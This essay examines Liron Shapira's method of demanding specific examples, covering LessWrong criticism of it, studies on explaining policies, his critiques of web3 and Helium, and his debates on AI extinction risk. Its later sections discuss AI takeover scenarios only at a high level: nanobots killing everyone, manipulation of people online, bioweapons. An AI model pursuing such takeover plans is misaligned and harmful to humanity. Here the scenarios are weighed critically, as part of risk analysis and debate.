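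This is a sensible limit, but it makes his treatment of Steve look unfair. If Mel's claim can pass because the listener thinks of an example, so can Steve's, as the example of Bob and his tuxedo shows. The commenter who had defended Steve also complained that Shapira didn't press Hanson about the gaps in his example, though an insured patient might see doctors more often and catch a disease earlier. Shapira replied that everyone has a good idea of what "health" means. Anyone can infer from Hanson's claim that a cancer patient with insurance is no more likely to survive than one without. That is true, and the meaning of "exploitation" is less clear, but it makes the test easier for a speaker who uses familiar words.

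Shapira's limit on the audience also affects the arithmetic. If Sophia talks mainly to experts, perhaps only 10% of the claims she hears are empty. Suppose that 90% of the empty claims fail the test and 10% of the sound ones do. Out of 1,000 claims, 90 empty and 90 sound ones will fail, so a claim that fails is as likely to be sound as empty.

### Can the request come too early?

In the comments on *How Specificity Works*, a reader worried that the sequence would make people better at arguing and worse at reasoning. The best thinkers this reader knew moved up the ladder of abstraction as well as down, often to find new ideas. The price of Shapira's copy of *To Kill a Mockingbird*, for example, depends on a system of publishing, so anyone who wants to change the price has to think about that system.

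The reader described a procedure from TRIZ, a problem-solving method from the Soviet Union. A person starts with a specific problem, restates it abstractly, looks for an abstract solution, and then makes that solution specific. If the problem is that authors earn too little from their books, the person might restate it using Marx's idea that workers need to own the means of production. This isn't a proposal yet, and asking what it would mean for one paperback could end the search before it produced anything. Shapira was imagining someone who already had a proposal, such as a government program that pays authors an hourly wage instead of royalties. That person could answer at once that Shapira would have paid only for shipping.

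Shapira kept asking for a case where being specific had done harm. The reader recalled a group exploring what people mean by "thinking" and "feeling", until someone insisted on defining the terms first. Shapira answered that asking for a definition doesn't move a conversation down the ladder of abstraction, which is consistent with what he had written about Steve.

The reader's better example came from the EA Hotel, a residence for people working on projects in effective altruism. A group there was trying to describe a certain kind of person in the community when someone asked what, specifically, they would expect to see. The reader thought the question was good but came too soon. It got the group stuck on their current description, and they took about 20 minutes to get back to exploring others. They later found a description everyone liked and moved on to examples without prompting.

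Shapira thought the question had clarified people's thinking, and that the group had lost time because nobody suggested considering another possibility. The reader had suggested exactly that, but the questioner wouldn't let the matter go. If this account is accurate, the insistence on specifics did cause the delay, and Shapira's explanation is wrong. Still, this is one participant's recollection, and the delay was only 20 minutes.

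The two tried summarizing each other's positions to make sure they understood each other. Shapira then proposed, as a compromise, that someone who puts forward a claim should try to give specifics, but someone who is still exploring ideas doesn't have to yet. The reader didn't object to this, but disagreed with Shapira's further claim that people should make their private thoughts specific whenever they get a chance, arguing that leaving a question open can be valuable too.

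Most of the objection goes away if the listener can tell whether the speaker is exploring an idea or making a claim. Steve was plainly making a claim, but the people at the EA Hotel were exploring, and a questioner could have found that out by asking.

The thread is also a small test of Shapira's method. The reader struggled to give examples, partly because the best ones would have seemed to blame people who might recognize themselves. Someone can therefore fail the test for reasons other than having an empty claim. But Shapira's persistence produced the EA Hotel story, which makes the objection much clearer than the reader's opening remarks about trees and forests.

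### Winning arguments or learning from them

Many readers disliked the tone of Part I. Shapira originally wrote that the average arguer couldn't meet a "preschool-level standard", and he imagined Steve winning over an audience by "sloshing around his mental ball pit". One reviewer thought Shapira had made up his mind about Uber beforehand and was picking apart and insulting an invented opponent. Another found the post annoying and boring, and said it fitted an unflattering picture outsiders have of LessWrong. Someone else pointed out that Uber was a political subject, so readers who sympathized with Steve would feel they had to defend him. That commenter would have preferred an example in which somebody caught Shapira himself being incoherent.

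The reviewer who had interviewed experts gave the most substantial version of this criticism. The reviewer said Part I assumes a "Combat Culture", in which people learn by attacking each other's arguments. This can work quickly when both people are eloquent and enjoy it, but someone who is slower or gets defensive may offer a point that isn't their real reason, or give up and say they don't know. The questioner then feels victorious but has gained only "more unjustified confidence". The reviewer recommended acting like a detective, looking for whatever is true in the other person's view and helping them express it.

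Shapira told the reviewer who thought his mind was made up that he had started with a good opinion of Uber, but that a coherent claim with even a little support would have changed it. He said he was trying in good faith to find a shared crux and couldn't do so until he knew what Steve was claiming. The dialogue only partly supports this. Even in the revised version, after Steve mentions McDonald's, Shapira asks whether they can conclude that Acme is actually helping the man. This question is a counterargument, and Steve spends most of the remaining conversation defending himself. He ends with "I don't know", which is the outcome the Combat Culture review warns about.

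Shapira accepted the complaint about tone. In a review of his own post, he said he had "gratuitously violated a bunch of important LW norms", though he still thought people undervalued specificity. He uses the skill several times a day and called it a lonely one, because he can't easily invite others to join in. He then revised the post. In the original dialogue, the driver had a sick child, no health insurance and credit cards maxed out on doctors' bills, while Uber took 25% of every dollar. Shapira replaced these details and removed the preschool remark, but kept the chess metaphor, the ball pit and the word "demolish". The Combat Culture reviewer thought the new version read much better but still didn't explain when being specific is the wrong thing to do.

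Not everyone found the method aggressive. One reader had been telling people that words like "commodification" mean nothing unless they can point to concrete effects, and thought Shapira's request for a mental picture of one driver was much friendlier than this approach. Another reader had hoped to win arguments with the method but said they had never managed to. Others praised the whole sequence, and one said it taught some key lessons better than anywhere else they knew of on the internet. LessWrong's moderators promoted Part II to the site's curated posts, praising the sequence for its concreteness and many examples.

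The sequence did less well in the site's annual review. Users nominated posts from 2019, reviewed those with at least two nominations, and then voted (*The LessWrong 2019 Review*, 2020). 88 people voted on 116 posts. Among voters with at least 1,000 karma, the points that users earn from other people's votes, *The Power to Demolish Bad Arguments* came 110th. *The Power to Teach Concepts Better*, Part VIII of the sequence, tied for 100th. LessWrong made a set of books, *The Engines of Cognition*, from the most popular essays, and the contents list in *Book Launch* (2021) has nothing by Shapira. Most posts from 2019 never reached the vote, so these rankings are better than they look. They measure how much people liked a post and wanted it in a book, not whether its method works.

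### Experiments on explaining policies

Psychologists have studied the related question of what happens when people try to spell out a political view and can't. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and colleagues (2013) asked Americans about policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Participants rated on seven-point scales how well they understood each policy and how strongly they supported or opposed it. They then explained, step by step, how the policy would work, and gave both ratings again. Afterward they rated their understanding lower, and their positions had moved toward the middle of the scale.

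In a second experiment, some participants listed reasons for their position instead of explaining the policy, and their views did not become more moderate. In a third, participants could donate a small bonus to a group that campaigned on the issue. Those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had given reasons.

Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated this work with larger samples in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. They ran the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 participants, and the third once, with 343. They registered their plans in advance, which kept them from choosing a favorable analysis after seeing the data. Participants again felt that they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions did not become significantly more moderate. A real Steve might therefore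 remain just as sure that Acme exploits people, even after becoming less sure that he understands the company.

The part of the finding that held up also supports the critics' point that a claim can have substance even if its supporter can't explain it. Cap-and-trade, for example, is a definite policy with written rules, even when its supporters can't say how it works. But these experiments asked people how a policy works, which is harder than describing one person it would affect, and nobody asked follow-up questions. They therefore don't show how often someone with a sound claim would fail Shapira's easier test, which is the rate required for the Bayes calculation.

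## How Shapira used the method on cryptocurrency and AI risk

Shapira applied the method to web3 a year or two after writing the sequence. Technology investors were promoting web3 as a plan to rebuild internet services on blockchains, the shared public ledgers that record who owns a cryptocurrency. In Stoa Conversations' *Liron Shapira on Specificity and AI Doom*, a podcast interview from about 2023, he says he used web3 to teach people about what he calls a hollow abstraction, a pitch that sounds sensible in general terms, so nobody can find a flaw in it, but no specific example fits it.

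### Web3 and the missing example

Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued for web3 in an August 2021 Twitter thread, *Going from Web 2 to Web 3*. He said new companies would beat the existing platforms by taking a smaller share of the money that passes through them. Of 8 million musicians on streaming services, fewer than 15,000 make more than $50,000 a year, which Dixon blamed on the services and the record labels. A musician who sells NFTs (ownership records on a blockchain) keeps over 90% of the revenue because the technology cuts out "layers of intermediaries".

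Shapira answered the next month in *Chris Dixon's Crypto Claims Are Logically Flimsy*, which he says makes heavy use of the power to demolish bad arguments. He wants a specific example of a crypto project that beats the best non-crypto alternative, and he can't see how Dixon's vision differs from what already exists.

Dixon did have examples, including the musician and the game Axie Infinity, which he says made over $1 billion in sales in a year and passed most of it on to users. His claim was therefore coherent by the sequence's own standard. Shapira was really asking for the comparison in a Value Prop Story, which here means what the musician gains from a blockchain over selling recordings from an ordinary website. That's a reasonable question for someone who wants investment, but a poor answer wouldn't make the pitch hollow.

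One commenter on Shapira's post gave five reasons to expect blockchains to push fees down. For instance, rivals can see how people use an app, and anyone who dislikes its fees can copy the code and charge less. Someone, probably Shapira, replied that blockchains have these properties but asked for a system in which the lower fees would justify the extra cost of a blockchain, and suggested working through a competitor to Spotify. The commenter thought judging a single company eight years ahead was unrealistic, and instead predicted that within ten years at least three major technology companies would have a blockchain app with 10 million monthly users.

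The disagreement became clearer, though the commenter never gave the example. Anyone can check the prediction in 2031, and it could come true even if nobody in 2021 could have named the apps. But it leaves out why any of those users would be better off.

In a follow-up, *Naval Ravikant and Chris Dixon Didn't Explain Any Web3 Use Cases*, Shapira complained that prominent investors could get far without anyone asking them to be specific. The economist Tyler Cowen, however, asked Marc Andreessen, the cofounder of Dixon's firm, how web3 would improve podcasts. Andreessen struggled for several minutes before answering that it was "injecting economics". The journalist Max Chafkin described the exchange in an article quoted beneath the DSHR's Blog post *Helium* (2022).

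Shapira's better argument against web3 doesn't depend on anyone failing to give an example. He made it in a December 2023 interview, which he later republished as *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?* A blockchain needs no trusted authority to stop people from spending the same coin twice, but doing this is very expensive. The expense is only worthwhile if no outside authority can overrule the ledger. If someone stole a token that represented Shapira's house, he would call the police and go on living there, so the token wouldn't determine who has the house. Nothing outside the ledger determines who holds a bitcoin, so he accepts cryptocurrency itself as a coherent use.

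This explains why good examples might be missing, which would remain unexplained however many investors failed to give one. An opponent could respond by looking for a case where people can't trust any authority. A country with a corrupt land registry may not qualify, because whoever controls the police there would still control the house.

None of this predicts prices. Bitcoin had risen from a low of about $15,000 to $38,000 by the time of the interview. Shapira had made about $6 million from an early investment in the crypto exchange Coinbase, and he attributes that to luck.

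### Helium had an example, and it was false

People often named Helium when they had to name a use for web3, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Helium caught lying that Lime and Salesforce use their network*. Helium is a wireless network for small devices such as trackers. Members of the public buy the hotspots that carry its traffic and receive a cryptocurrency, HNT, in return. Its best-known customer was supposedly Lime, which was said to use the network to track its rental scooters.

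On 26 July 2022, Shapira posted a thread about Helium's finances that spread widely. Investors had put in $365 million and the public had spent $250 million on hotspots, but customers were paying only about $6,500 a month to use the network. That figure covers the credits customers spent in June, excluding those used to set up hotspots, record their locations and process payments. With more than 500,000 hotspots in use, that is about a cent per hotspot. Owners had hoped to earn $100 a month but were getting about $20. Shapira said almost all of that $20 came from investment in the network and speculation on HNT.

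Reporters then started calling the customers. According to DSHR's Blog, Lime told Mashable that it had tested Helium for a month or two in 2019 and had had no relationship with it since. Salesforce, whose logo was on Helium's website, told The Verge that it wasn't a partner either. CoinGeek reported that Helium's cofounder Amir Haleem replied to Shapira that the network was "just getting started". Fortune's *What the Helium grift tells us about crypto* (2022) doubted that demand was real but stopped short of concluding that the founders had acted in bad faith.

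Helium's story would have passed Shapira's test, because a scooter company that wants to know where its scooters are is a specific customer with a specific problem. The story was false, but the example was useful because it gave reporters someone to call. Shapira himself looked up Helium's revenue.

### Doom Debates and the Doom Train

Shapira started Doom Debates, a show about whether AI will destroy humanity, in 2024. In the Stoa Conversations interview, he had put the risk at about 30% over the next 20 years. By December 2023, his P(doom), or estimated probability of such a catastrophe, was 50% by 2040. In 2026, he put it at 50% by 2050.

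He calls the number a ballpark figure that could also be written as 10% to 90%, because it averages over very different futures. In one, governments cooperate to stop AI, and in another, an AI rapidly improves itself. When people accuse him of making the number up, Shapira asks them to start at 0.01% instead. Most people would agree that this is too low, which rules out extreme confidence but doesn't justify an estimate near 50%. Robin Hanson put the risk below 1% when the two debated in 2024, according to *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, and even an estimate of 0.5% would be well above 0.01%.

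To find out where a guest disagrees, Shapira uses what he calls the Doom Train. He explained it in 2025 in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, an episode made jointly with the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy. Each stop is a reason for rejecting the argument for catastrophe, and a guest gets off at the ones they find convincing:

- Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may be a century or more away. Hanson gets off here.
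- There may be little room above human intelligence.
- Very intelligent AIs may become moral. This denies the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.
- AIs may have no reason to seek power. This denies instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal.
- People may manage to align AI, or make it pursue what they want, as they have solved other hard problems. Shapira associates this stop with the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

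Shapira says that anyone who isn't convinced by any of these objections ends up with a high P(doom), but that doesn't quite follow. Someone could think each objection is probably wrong and give the argument an 80% chance of surviving each one, assuming it survived those before. Over five objections, that gives a P(doom) of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With a 60% chance each time, it is about 8%.

The train resembles the sequence because it makes people replace general optimism with a specific objection. But Shapira credits a different technique, double crux, for the show's debates, and he doesn't present the train as an application of the specificity test.

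In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)* (2026), Shapira asked Lumpenspace, a writer who wants AI development to speed up, for his P(doom). Lumpenspace first said it was very low, then separated two meanings. He put the chance of a universe with nothing of value in it close to zero, but the chance of one without biological humans at perhaps 30%. When Shapira asked by what year, Lumpenspace said at first that he had no idea, then that it would take two generations at most. The questions were useful because they showed that the two men disagreed less about whether humans will survive than about whether it would matter if they didn't.

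Lumpenspace also claimed that a superintelligence wouldn't have boring goals. This time Shapira supplied the example himself, an AI that wants only to fill the universe with copies of itself. It becomes more intelligent because that helps it conquer territory, posts intelligent guards at the border, and fills the middle with dumb copies. Lumpenspace answered that a rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would beat it. Neither changed his mind, but by the end they agreed that their disagreement was about whether an AI can keep improving itself without its goals changing.

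Such endings are normal, since guests almost never move, as Shapira said in the joint episode. He said his greatest victory was getting one guest to raise his P(doom) by five percentage points. He also spends more than half his time restating the guest's position, and may need the full two hours to pin it down. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira reports that some viewers complained that the Hanson debate had felt more like an interview. He values the episodes as a catalogue of what people believe, and hopes that undecided listeners shift a little each time. Shapira has also shifted his own view after talking to a guest, the researcher David Duvenaud, and now takes more seriously the risk that people gradually lose their economic power to AI.

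With general audiences, Shapira recommends "zooming out", which means saying something short and broadly accurate without the caveats. When Eneasz Brodski, one of the hosts, asked for an example, Shapira said he would tell someone that he thinks human-level AI is coming soon and we aren't prepared for it, and then ask what they think. This is good conversational advice, but it goes up the ladder of abstraction. "Not prepared" could refer to unemployment, fraud or human extinction, and a listener might agree with the sentence without accepting anything Shapira believes. The economist Noah Smith had a different objection to Shapira's approach. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot*, Smith told him that he and Yudkowsky had achieved no AI safety policy at all because they talk to policymakers as if they were on LessWrong.

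### How, specifically, would AI kill everyone?

People who doubt Shapira's forecast can ask him for an example too, as Caleb Ontiveros politely did when he interviewed him for Stoa Conversations. Ontiveros had just remarked that someone who can't make a mysterious hypothesis more specific may not be talking about anything. Shapira then described an AI so intelligent that it could choose where the atoms in the universe should go and easily move them there. Ontiveros said he didn't follow and asked whether Shapira meant something like nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules.

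Shapira said it might be, but that nobody can know which technology such an AI would use. When asked why the task would be easy, he compared it to the board game Go. A person who plays against the best Go program can't predict its moves but can be sure it will win. Ontiveros asked whether every problem is like Go, given enough intelligence. Shapira said yes, and added that the universe is just a much larger domain.

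The comparison shows that someone can predict a result without predicting the steps. But people trust the Go program because they have seen it win, and anyone who wants a specific example can replay one of those games. Nobody has a record of AIs defeating humanity. Go also has fixed rules under which one player must win, and even a perfect player would lose from a bad enough position. Part of the disagreement is whether humanity's position against a superintelligence is that strong, so the comparison can't settle it.

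Lumpenspace pressed much harder on a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI secretly builds tiny robots that kill everyone on Earth at the same moment. He accepted that AI might develop nanotechnology, and that humanity might die in some other way, but thought that physics ruled out this plan. Shapira dropped the claim that everyone would die at the same moment and proposed the same week instead. When Lumpenspace asked how the robots would communicate, Shapira suggested a few antennas. Lumpenspace replied that a billion robots would need ten times the usable radio band. Shapira thought a couple of power plants would provide enough energy, but Lumpenspace asked how the robots would travel for kilometers.

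Lumpenspace complained that Shapira was waving the details away. Shapira replied that "there's a way to hand wave smartly", arguing that people can be confident a problem is solvable without being able to solve it. He compared Lumpenspace to a regional chess player explaining why Magnus Carlsen can't get past his queen. Lumpenspace answered that Carlsen still has to follow the rules of chess.

Shapira finally offered to do without nanotechnology, saying a superintelligence could take control of humanity with 2026 technology by using the internet very well and understanding human psychology. They agreed that the power of a superintelligence was one of their cruxes and moved on.

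A critic could reasonably call this an exemption from Shapira's own test. Steve couldn't have saved his claim about Acme by saying that a better economist would find an exploited worker. In the Stoa Conversations interview, Shapira mocks web3 supporters who couldn't explain the idea and referred him to someone smarter, such as Andreessen, but on AI he also refers his critics to a smarter intelligence, one that doesn't exist yet. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related complaint that Yudkowsky and his coauthor Nate Soares offer no theory that data could prove false.

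The two appeals differ in one way. Andreessen's intelligence has nothing to do with whether web3 is useful, whereas the claim about AI is that a far more intelligent agent would find methods people haven't thought of. Lumpenspace had already granted that such agents are coming, so he couldn't object to every mention of their abilities, though he could ask what limits those abilities have.

Shapira can also pass the test as he wrote it, since it requires only one invented story and his fallback is nearly enough. In that story, an AI takes over by manipulating people online. This makes it a dictator but leaves everyone alive, so the story needs another step, such as the AI using farmland for power plants because it no longer needs people. Shapira also doesn't always avoid the question. A 2026 interview, *Living with a 50% P(Doom)*, has a chapter called "The Bioweapon Kill Scenario". The claim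 that AI could kill everyone is therefore coherent, and critics who call it meaningless are mistaken.

How likely a catastrophe is remains a separate question, and a detailed story can mislead readers about it in both directions. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true, because the AI, the robots and the antennas must all turn out as described. Suppose that Shapira's 50% includes 2 percentage points for the nanobot plan. If Lumpenspace proved that plan impossible, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 0.48 / 0.98, or about 49%. Likewise, a convincing account of the nanobots would do very little to justify the other 48 points.

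Lumpenspace's questions still matter, because every route to catastrophe depends on a superintelligence being able to overcome human resistance and physical limits. If one plan after another failed on energy, communication or time, that shared assumption would start to look doubtful, and Shapira's estimate ought to fall by much more than a point. But he would have to concede that the plans had failed. On Twitter, Shapira insists that opponents concede one argument before moving to another. Against Lumpenspace, he conceded the timing but moved from nanobots to the internet while still maintaining that the nanobots would work.

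In his current case, Shapira says little about how an AI would take over. *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?* lists three claims he defended against a series of challengers at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, in June 2026: that godlike AI is coming soon, that people won't align the first such systems, and that the result would be lethal even if they did. The takeover story doesn't support the first two claims, since it starts with a superintelligence that is already hostile. Hanson, who thinks superintelligence may well be more than a century away, could accept that the whole story is possible and still keep his estimate below 1%.
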